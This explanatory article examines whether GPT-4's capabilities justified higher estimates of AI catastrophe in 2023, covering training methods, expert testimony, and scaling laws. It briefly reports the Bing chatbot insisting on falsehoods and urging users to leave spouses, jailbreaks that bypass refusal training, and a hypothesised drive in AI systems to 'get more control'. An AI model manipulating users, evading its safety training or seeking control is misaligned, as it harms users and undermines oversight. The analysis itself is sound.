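# GPT-4's capabilities as grounds for higher estimates of AI catastrophe in 2023

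## What GPT-4 was, and how a capability can bear on a catastrophe estimate

GPT-4 is a large language model, a computer program that continues text, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It could write software and answer questions in most school and university subjects, and it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the months that followed, a number of researchers and commentators cited GPT-4, or chatbots released around the same time, as a reason they now thought an AI catastrophe more likely. Some of them gave a catastrophe estimate, which is a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, usually by a given date. People in the field often call it p(doom).

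### Pretraining and preference training

OpenAI trains its models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, engineers run an enormous amount of text through the model, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. If *p* is 1/2, the loss at that token is 0.69; if *p* is 1/100, it is 4.6. The model learns as much grammar and chemistry as helps to lower the loss, without anyone programming them in.

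What comes out of pretraining continues text, and that is different from answering a question. After an exam question it may well produce another exam question, because web pages often run that way. In announcing GPT-4, OpenAI noted that the pretrained model needs careful prompting before it will answer questions at all. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, dealt with this mismatch in three steps:

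1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The team adjusted the language model by trial and error so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

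This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. It needs very little data. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 requests, while according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens. RLHF still made the model much more useful. Contractors preferred the outputs of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

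Preference training has much less effect on what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, and it credited the exam results mainly to pretraining. To make GPT-4 refuse harmful requests, OpenAI added a further reward during RLHF, with GPT-4 itself grading each answer against a written set of rules. But if the abilities come from pretraining, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the explanation, and a jailbreak (an input that gets a preference-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse) can bring it out.

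A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the most cited, has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so blind guessing scores 25%. Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples in the model's input before the real question, without retraining the model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this method central to their tests of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score matched the best systems that other researchers had trained specifically for the task. Such scores can mislead if the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination that Brown and colleagues were already checking for in 2020.

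### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It finished training an improved series, GPT-3.5, in early 2022, and later called it a "test run" for the system used to train GPT-4. ChatGPT, the product that brought language models to the general public, was a preference-trained version of GPT-3.5. It appeared on 30 November 2022 (the date of a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch post that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

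On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. The company said the chatbot ran on a next-generation OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name the model. The chatbot soon became notorious, and Fortune (2023) mentioned episodes in which chatbots of this kind insisted on false information or tried to talk users into leaving their spouses. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers (Capelouto, 2023). GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed the same afternoon that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as many had assumed.

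| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 finishes training |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes pretraining |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft previews the Bing chatbot, built on an early GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 under its own name |

The order of events makes some testimony from 2023 hard to interpret. People alarmed by ChatGPT in December 2022 were reacting to a model that had finished training many months earlier, while those alarmed by Bing in February were reacting to GPT-4, probably without being sure of it. Someone who said in April that "recent chatbots" had changed their mind could have meant either. GPT-4 also existed before ChatGPT did, so a cutoff at the end of 2022 separates what the public knew before and after, but doesn't show what OpenAI's own staff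 had seen.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's number of parameters, its 96 layers and its training settings, along with the same details for seven smaller models. For GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that the model is a Transformer, the neural-network design used in earlier GPT models, and that it was pretrained on publicly available and licensed data, then trained further with RLHF. Most of the pretraining data ended in September 2021. The company also published a long list of exam and benchmark scores, and an account of tests in which outside experts tried to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the construction of the dataset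 and the training method.

The gaps limit what outsiders can conclude. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it published the graph. The graph shows that the prediction was good, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers cannot tell how much more compute GPT-4 used than GPT-3. They would need that figure to decide whether GPT-4's abilities were ahead of the trend or in line with its compute. OpenAI also checked its training data for contamination by exam questions and, where it found some, reported the lower of two scores, but nobody else could repeat the check without the dataset.

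### The two factors in a catastrophe estimate

Four days before GPT-4's release, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy announced an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), who ran it, asked two questions. What is the probability that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043? If AGI comes by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system? By AGI they meant roughly an AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less.

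That separation is the useful way to take a catastrophe estimate apart. Let *A* be the event that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by some date, and *C* a catastrophe that this AI causes. Since *C* cannot happen without *A*,

P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*C* | *A*).

Here P(*A*) is the arrival probability and P(*C* | *A*) is the conditional risk. Both must refer to the same date. The contest's two questions use 2043 and 2070, so their answers cannot be multiplied without adjustment.

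Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2043 and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Their estimate of catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. If they see GPT-4, decide advanced AI is closer, and raise the 40% to 60%, the estimate rises to 6%. It would also rise to 6% if they kept the 40% and raised the conditional risk from 10% to 15%. Making both changes would raise it to 9%. So two people can report the same rise for different reasons, and evidence that refutes one person's reason may not affect the other's.

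The factors can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Someone impressed by that might raise the arrival probability to 60% but lower the conditional risk to 6%, which would reduce their overall estimate to 3.6%. News that advanced AI is near can raise the estimate by at most a ninth for someone who already gave it a 90% chance of arriving by the chosen date. If the estimate has no date and the person expects advanced AI eventually, its nearness adds nothing directly, though having less time to prepare could raise the conditional risk.

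Experts in 2023 disagreed about each factor. IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse* is a scorecard of public statements by 22 prominent figures. Their views on AGI's arrival ranged from that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, to that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that AGI was no closer than thirty years earlier. Views on catastrophe ranged from that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued long before GPT-4 that an AI far beyond human ability would probably escape control and destroy civilisation, to that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed such scenarios as science fiction.

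An estimate also depends on which disasters it includes. One entry in the contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%, given AGI by 2070, and from all AGI-related causes at about 12%. Two people who quote those figures may differ only in which disasters they are counting.

### Four routes from a capability to a higher estimate

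GPT-4 caused no catastrophic harm, so any argument that its capabilities justify a higher estimate of AI catastrophe needs a further inference. People made that inference in four ways.

The simplest way a capability can raise a catastrophe estimate is by suggesting that advanced AI is nearer. If GPT-4 did in 2023 what someone had expected of a model in 2030, that person should expect advanced AI sooner and assign a higher probability to its arrival by a given date. Exam and benchmark scores support this argument, as does "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study in which Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks they devised. The argument is weakest where it infers general ability from scores. OpenAI itself observed that GPT-4 made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence elsewhere.

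Capabilities can also affect the estimate by arriving unforeseen. If a larger model has abilities that smaller ones lacked and nobody predicted, a developer might build something dangerous before knowing it was dangerous. That raises the conditional risk, whatever one thinks about timelines. The evidence comes from scaling experiments, which compare models of different sizes on the same tasks, and from the debate over "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-4 can be cited on both sides, since OpenAI forecast its loss accurately but conceded in the same document that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

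Models may also already act dangerously. Red-teamers test for this by deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to do this, and in one of their examples an early version of GPT-4 gave a method for making a dangerous chemical. A model that helps a malicious user is evidence about misuse, but only weak evidence that a future system would pursue aims of its own, and many of the largest catastrophe estimates rest on the possibility that one would.

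Another possibility is that safety training does not hold. The evidence for this includes jailbreaks and the conduct of the Bing chatbot. The worry is that preference training suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, and that it will work no better when those abilities are much greater. How far this raises the conditional risk depends on how much we can infer from the failures of 2023 methods about later methods applied to later models.

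Expert testimony does not belong to any one of these four routes. When a researcher says that GPT-4 changed his mind, outsiders learn that his estimate changed but still have to find out which route applies.

The same objection applies to all of these kinds of evidence, that they may have been available before GPT-4. By December 2022, the public record included GPT-3, ChatGPT, two strong Google models called PaLM and Minerva, and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training compute. Someone who had followed these developments had grounds to expect something like GPT-4, and an expected result should change an estimate less than a surprising one. The question for each kind of evidence is therefore what GPT-4 showed that was not already public at the end of 2022.

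## Expert testimony: what researchers said had changed their minds

Readers can at least check the dates when a researcher says that a chatbot changed his mind. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI, Microsoft and the testers they engaged could have knowingly reacted to GPT-4 before 14 March 2023. An outsider who changed his mind in February must therefore have had another reason, unless he had used the Bing chatbot without knowing that it ran on GPT-4. Several of the best-known researchers also named what had impressed them, and some of it was older than GPT-4.

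### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, had worked at Google since 2013. In 2015 he suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070, according to a New Statesman article of 21 June 2023. By May 2023 he had left Google and was telling reporters that AI might wipe out humanity.

On 2 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person and could already do simple reasoning, though not as well as people. Given the rate of progress, he expected it to improve quickly. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) presented those remarks alongside an interview published the same day by MIT Technology Review, in which Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Readers of both interviews would conclude that GPT-4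 had changed his mind.

The dates suggest that something before GPT-4's release changed Hinton's mind. Time's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a profile based on an interview with him, describes a "slow eureka moment" over the course of February 2023. Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman that Hinton emailed him that month to say he was worried about the rate of progress and thought "we had a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years". Hinton recorded an interview with CBS on 1 March, according to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). He said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less, a remark also quoted in the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023). CBS published the interview on 25 March, eleven days after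 GPT-4 came out, so viewers could easily have taken it as a comment on GPT-4.

Hinton's worry may have begun in 2022, the date given in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, which summarises his interview with the New York Times. He told the newspaper that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. A start in 2022 fits with his view hardening in February 2023. Lazarus (2023, *The godfather of AI*) met Hinton on 1 May, the day the New York Times broke the news of his departure from Google, and heard that he had been unable to sleep for months. GPT-4 had then been public for less than seven weeks. Hinton could have tried it through Bing in February, but the systems he named when he explained his change of mind were mostly others.

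Geoffrey Hinton said one of the things that changed his mind was Google's PaLM, which the company announced in April 2022. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* quotes him as saying that PaLM "could actually explain why a joke was funny". Hinton worked at Google, so he did not have to wait for a public chatbot to learn what PaLM could do.

His other reason was an argument about digital computers in general. Every copy of a model has the same parameters. Suppose a company runs *n* copies and gives each a different batch of text. Copy *i* works out Δ*ᵢ*, the change to the parameters that would improve its own predictions. The company then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy:

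*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

Each copy has now learned something from all the text, although it processed only one batch. People cannot share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. They have to put what they know into sentences, and listeners learn slowly from those. Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned.

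Hinton also estimated that ChatGPT had about one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain. (OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's size.) Yet Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he told a conference on 3 May that such models know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person. He reasoned that if a system stores more knowledge in fewer connections, its way of learning may be better than the brain's. In Time's profile, he says digital intelligence may already be better than the brain and is "just not scaled up quite as big".

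The argument about copies accurately describes training, but it was not new in 2023, since engineers had been spreading the training of neural networks over many processors in this way for years. It also did not describe GPT-4 in use. OpenAI stated in its technical report that GPT-4 does not learn from experience, so nothing from one copy's conversation with a user reaches the other copies unless the company trains the model again. The comparison of size is weaker. Someone who read 250 words a minute, ten hours a day, for 70 years would get through about 4 billion words, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A model trained on fifty times as much text as anyone could read in a lifetime may know more simply for that reason, whatever the merits of its learning method.

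Both arguments concern the arrival probability, meaning how capable AI will become and how soon. Hinton argued differently for the conditional risk. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that people will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that such systems will find that "get more control" helps with almost any goal. He also feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI as a weapon. GPT-4's exam results are not evidence about either point. Hinton conceded to the New Statesman that nobody knows what motives existing models have, if they have any.

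He was also reluctant to give a number. When CBS asked him on 1 March for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between 0 and 100 per cent, adding that it was "not inconceivable". The email Grosse remembered from a few weeks earlier was much blunter. Hinton may have spoken more carefully in public while he still worked for Google, or Grosse may have remembered the email as blunter than it was. In a June 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that he often gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe people out, and that the figure is "just gut".

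### Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, changed his public position more. In a 2017 talk he urged his audience to set aside their fears because AI was still very far from mastering the world as well as a two-year-old does. When the New Statesman reminded him of this on 12 June 2023, he agreed that he used to argue much as LeCun still did. "But then came ChatGPT", he said. He had thought machines were decades away from passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

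He was struck most by how little new science the gain had needed. As he described it, GPT-4's leap came from more data and more powerful computers. If scale alone could do that much, better algorithms might do far more, and he thought he knew roughly what was missing and that adding it might take only a few years. This is a better argument than astonishment alone, because it gives a reason to expect further progress. But it holds only if scale alone produced GPT-4, and OpenAI had not disclosed enough for outsiders to check that. And ChatGPT owed much to RLHF, which was a change in method rather than scale.

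He had given a similar reason in the spring for signing the open letter that called for a pause in training larger models, writing that there had been an "unexpected acceleration". His revised estimate, with 90% confidence, was that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. This estimate covers only when such AI might arrive, so someone could accept it and still think the risk of catastrophe after that is tiny.

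Critics of deep learning liked to cite Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and self-reference. In The Economist in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time. Hofstadter concluded that it was unaware that it had no idea what it was saying.

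A year later, in a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023, he called AI's progress terrifying and said he thought about it practically all the time. He said ChatGPT and GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that very soon they might be far more intelligent. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind. Now part of him thought it would take five years and part of him thought twenty, and he had no way of knowing. He was unsure whether this would mean the end of humanity, but he found it conceivable.

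Hofstadter's views had been changing long before GPT-4. He had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, and in the interview he traced the collapse of his old beliefs through Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, programs that beat the best Go players, and machine translation.

Hofstadter named one technical surprise, which he found unsettling. Language models are "feed-forward", meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction with no loops, and he would never have expected deep thinking from such a network. GPT-4 and GPT-3, which he had dismissed, are both feed-forward Transformers. However, a language model runs once for each token and takes its own previous output as part of its next input, so a loop does run through the text it has written so far. Researchers disagree about how much thinking such a loop allows, but it makes deep thinking from a feed-forward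 network less puzzling.

### The pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, issued the letter that Bengio signed. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Taylor counted more than 1,100 prominent signatories that month, and by May the total had passed 27,000.

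The letter's notes show which of its claims depended on GPT-4. It supports the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" by citing OpenAI's technical report and the "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" study, both about GPT-4 and both then less than a month old. Its sources for the claim that such systems can pose profound risks are mostly older, and include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, both written before GPT-3 was trained. The letter's case for danger was therefore largely in print before 2020, and GPT-4 made it more urgent.

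A signature is poor evidence that someone had changed his mind. Elon Musk signed, but he had warned in 2014 that something "seriously dangerous" might happen within five years, or ten at most. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks language models are a poor route to general intelligence, also signed. He said his immediate worry was the wide use of unreliable AI, which could do harm without being superintelligent. Hinton, who had changed his mind, did not sign. He did not want to criticise Google or its rivals in public before resigning, according to the New York Times article quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, a forum thread.

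Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In an essay for Time that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. On a podcast the same week, he said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to, and that he was worried about the next model.

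Yudkowsky's remark is useful because he named GPT-4, spoke within three weeks of its release, and compared the model with his own expectation. It still gives outsiders little evidence about catastrophe. He had published much the same forecast of extinction in 2022, for reasons unrelated to exam scores. Of the two factors, his estimate of conditional risk was already near its maximum, so GPT-4 could only move his expected date earlier.

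The table lists what each witness said had changed their mind. "Earlier model" means one that was public, or that its developer had described, by the end of 2022.

| Witness | Date of statement | Evidence named | Type of evidence | What the witness stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | OpenAI's technical report; the "Sparks" study | GPT-4 itself | Alarm, no probability |
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | GPT-4 smarter than he had expected | GPT-4 itself | Extinction as the most likely result, as in 2022 |
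| Hinton | May 2023 | PaLM's explanation of a joke | Earlier model | Alarm, no probability |
| Hinton | May 2023 | GPT-4's knowledge and simple reasoning | GPT-4 itself | Shorter timeline |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Identical copies can pool what they learn | Argument that rests on no demonstration | Alarm, no probability |
| Bengio | June 2023 | ChatGPT, then GPT-4's gains from scale | Earlier model and GPT-4 | Shorter timeline; his revised range was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
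| Hofstadter | June 2023 | The knowledge and speed of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Earlier model and GPT-4 | Alarm and a shorter timeline, no probability |

In these statements, no one gave a probability of catastrophe before GPT-4 and a higher one after it. The people described as having raised their estimates mostly said that advanced AI seemed closer or that they were frightened.

### Those who saw the same model and were not moved

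GPT-4 did not change LeCun's mind, though he had the same training and the same prize as Hinton and Bengio. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that he had tweeted his disagreement with the premise of the pause letter. On 2 April 2023 he called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". On 14 April he wrote that the field was still "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems do not. This second claim concerns a separate factor from the first, and implies that human-level AI is further off than Hinton thinks. The first claim is about the conditional risk, and LeCun defended it by proposing that engineers write an objective (the quantity a system tries to maximise) that rules out harmful behaviour. Bengio answered that experience in deep learning shows how hard it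 is to write such an objective, since systems tend to find loopholes.

Rodney Brooks objected to the way people interpret performances like GPT-4's. When a person answers a hard question well, we infer that they can do many related things, and we are usually right. Brooks told IEEE Spectrum in May 2023 that this inference fails for AI systems, which can perform well on one task without the general competence a person would have. In his view, language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like. This is a serious objection to any argument that infers general intelligence from a few striking successes, but it has less force against someone who has tested a model on many tasks and recorded its failures too.

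After Hinton appeared on *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Marcus similarly objected in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton had not dealt with mimicry or reliability. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences that sound as though a thinking person wrote them. Marcus's example was LaMDA, another Google language model, whose output included a claim to enjoy spending time with friends and family. He did not see how a system with such a loose grip on reality could be very intelligent. David Barber, who directs University College London's AI centre, told the New Statesman that nobody gives these systems the agency they would need to carry out the threats people describe.

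Hinton said his dispute with LeCun came down to whether ChatGPT understands what it produces. He argued that it does. To be really good at predicting the next word, he told Rothman, a system has to understand the words that came before, so training it to predict well forces it to understand. In one example of his favourite sort of test, he asked ChatGPT to explain a line he had written, "Fox News is an oxy moron." Its first answer was that the line implied Fox News was fake news. After Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", he was astonished that its next answer connected Fox News with the addictive drug OxyContin.

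The anecdote is weaker evidence than Hinton's reaction suggests. It describes one trial, ChatGPT missed the point until Hinton gave a hint, and Rothman does not record which model was running. But Hinton had just made up the joke, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have copied its second answer from an explanation in its training data. A sceptic would want a test with fifty new jokes, no hints and a count of the failures.

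A catastrophe estimate also may not need to depend on the answer. Grosse thought it irrelevant whether powerful systems are conscious. He said that systems can be both clueless and highly capable, and that what matters is how far they can influence and control people. On that view, Marcus's claim about mimicry and Hinton's warning about danger could both be correct. Unreliability matters more directly, since a system that often fails would struggle to carry out a long plan against human opposition. But later models might be more reliable, and Hinton and Grosse expected them to be.

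All 22 people in IEEE Spectrum's scorecard could see what GPT-4 did, but its performance did not settle even the question of whether AGI was near. Yudkowsky and Brooks, who both followed the field closely, stood at opposite ends. Most of the gap between them must come from what they already believed about language, reasoning and computers. The magazine chose people for their prominence, so surveys are better suited than the scorecard to showing which view was more common among researchers.

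### What a change of mind is evidence of

A researcher's testimony is good evidence of what impressed him, but whether it should have impressed him depends partly on what he had expected. A large change of mind can mean that his earlier view was badly informed. LeCun made this point when he wrote that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". Hinton more or less agreed in 2025, when he said that he had been slow to recognise a risk that others had seen 20 years earlier. Hinton is an expert in how neural networks learn, so his opinion that they learn well deserves more weight than his forecasts of when machines will overtake people or what they will do then.

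People's later accounts of why they changed their minds are less reliable than the fact that they did. Hinton's accounts, for example, varied. In March 2023 he recalled having expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years; in May he recalled thinking that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer. He cited GPT-4 to the BBC. In a lecture that October, described in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he cited ChatGPT, PaLM and the advantages of copying. Rothman's profile in November described him growing uneasy as he used ChatGPT. In June 2025 he said that ChatGPT had changed things for the general population, but that the change came for him when he realised how much better digital minds are at sharing what they know.

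These accounts need not contradict each other, because a slow change of mind can have several causes, and a person asked for the turning point will name whichever one comes to mind. But no single account, such as the BBC interview, proves that GPT-4 was the cause. The February email and the March recording are better evidence on that question because both predate the model's release, though Grosse described the email only months later.

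The researchers' testimonies also shouldn't be counted as separate observations. Hinton says his conversation with Grosse encouraged him to leave Google and speak out. Bengio was in touch with Hinton. Hofstadter, in the same interview in which he described his terror, mentioned seeing Hinton express regret about his life's work in another interview. Each may have reached his view independently, but some of the alarm probably passed from one to another. Newspapers add a further bias because they are more likely to cover a pioneer who turns against his invention than one who carries on as before.

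## What language models had already shown by the end of 2022

In April 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Google published PaLM's explanations of jokes, which helped change Geoffrey Hinton's mind. Other abilities that surprised people in GPT-4 also had precedents, which are the baseline for judging how much GPT-4 added. The public could use some of these earlier models but knew the others only from papers.

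### Scaling laws

Developers could estimate the effect of a larger training run before paying for it. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the model, the data or the compute grew, while the network's depth and width made little difference. For compute, the curve is

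*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute, provided the developer divides it efficiently between a bigger model and more training. The team fitted the constants to its results and got 0.050 for α, which sets how fast the loss falls, and 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days for *C*₀. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The value of *C*₀ depends on how the developer splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

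For a training run of 1 petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of about 2.66, which is what a model would score if it gave every correct token a probability of 7%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.66 × 10^(−0.050), or 2.37, equivalent to a probability of 9.4%. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 2.11, equivalent to 12%. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%, so halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

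The curve has to flatten somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their formulas contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the trend to fail by then. By their rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token, training GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Anyone who extrapolated the curve far beyond GPT-3 was therefore using it in a range where Kaplan and colleagues had doubted it would hold.

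Their advice on how to spend compute did not last. For a tenfold increase they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to that conclusion. At DeepMind, Google's sister company, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They put the disagreement down partly to a setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Their own formula separates the two ingredients:

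*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Nearly all of its avoidable loss came from having too little text. To test this, the team spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. (The third decimal means little, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence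 intervals of the fit.)

That small improvement in loss came with a large one on MMLU, where Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Nobody could have worked out either result from the formula, because it predicts only loss. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this in 2020, comparing loss to economic growth, which is smooth overall but can't be used to tell which technologies will drive it. Anyone who used scaling laws to estimate when advanced AI would arrive therefore had to add a much less precise guess about which abilities come with which loss.

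The Chinchilla paper, published in March 2022, gave readers a firm reason to expect better models soon. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on about 4 trillion tokens, and GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI could improve a good deal on GPT-3 without making it larger, if it could find the text and pay for the longer training run.

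### GPT-3 and arithmetic

In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests for GPT-3, each with 2,000 random problems phrased in plain English. They used few-shot prompting and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. GPT-3 scored 100% on adding two-digit numbers and 80.2% on adding three-digit numbers. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit addition problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. It multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29.2% of the time.

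GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, though OpenAI had not set out to teach it, and it does not seem to have memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which are hard to explain if it was recalling answers. The next-largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and scored below 10% on the other arithmetic tests, which makes this an early case of an ability appearing abruptly with scale.

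GPT-3's other results were mixed. It solved 65.2% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, on which applicants averaged 57%. When about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from human ones, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3 could almost never restore a word spelled backwards. It works with tokens that usually cover several letters, which makes spelling harder for it than for a child. Its failures on some tasks did not predict where it would succeed, so a person who tried only one or two tasks could have formed almost any opinion of it.

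### Codex: one try and a hundred

OpenAI next trained a GPT model further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the software site GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark called HumanEval to measure the resulting model, Codex. Each of its 164 problems describes a small function in English, and the model has to write the code. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests when run, 7.7 per problem on average. This is stricter than comparing the program with a reference solution, since a program can look right and still fail.

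Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each, while GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred tries at each, Codex wrote at least one correct program for 70.2%.

The two scores measure different things. The team generated *n* = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number *c* that passed. The chance that a random selection of *k* of those programs includes at least one that works is

pass@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* failures) / (ways to choose *k* from all *n*)

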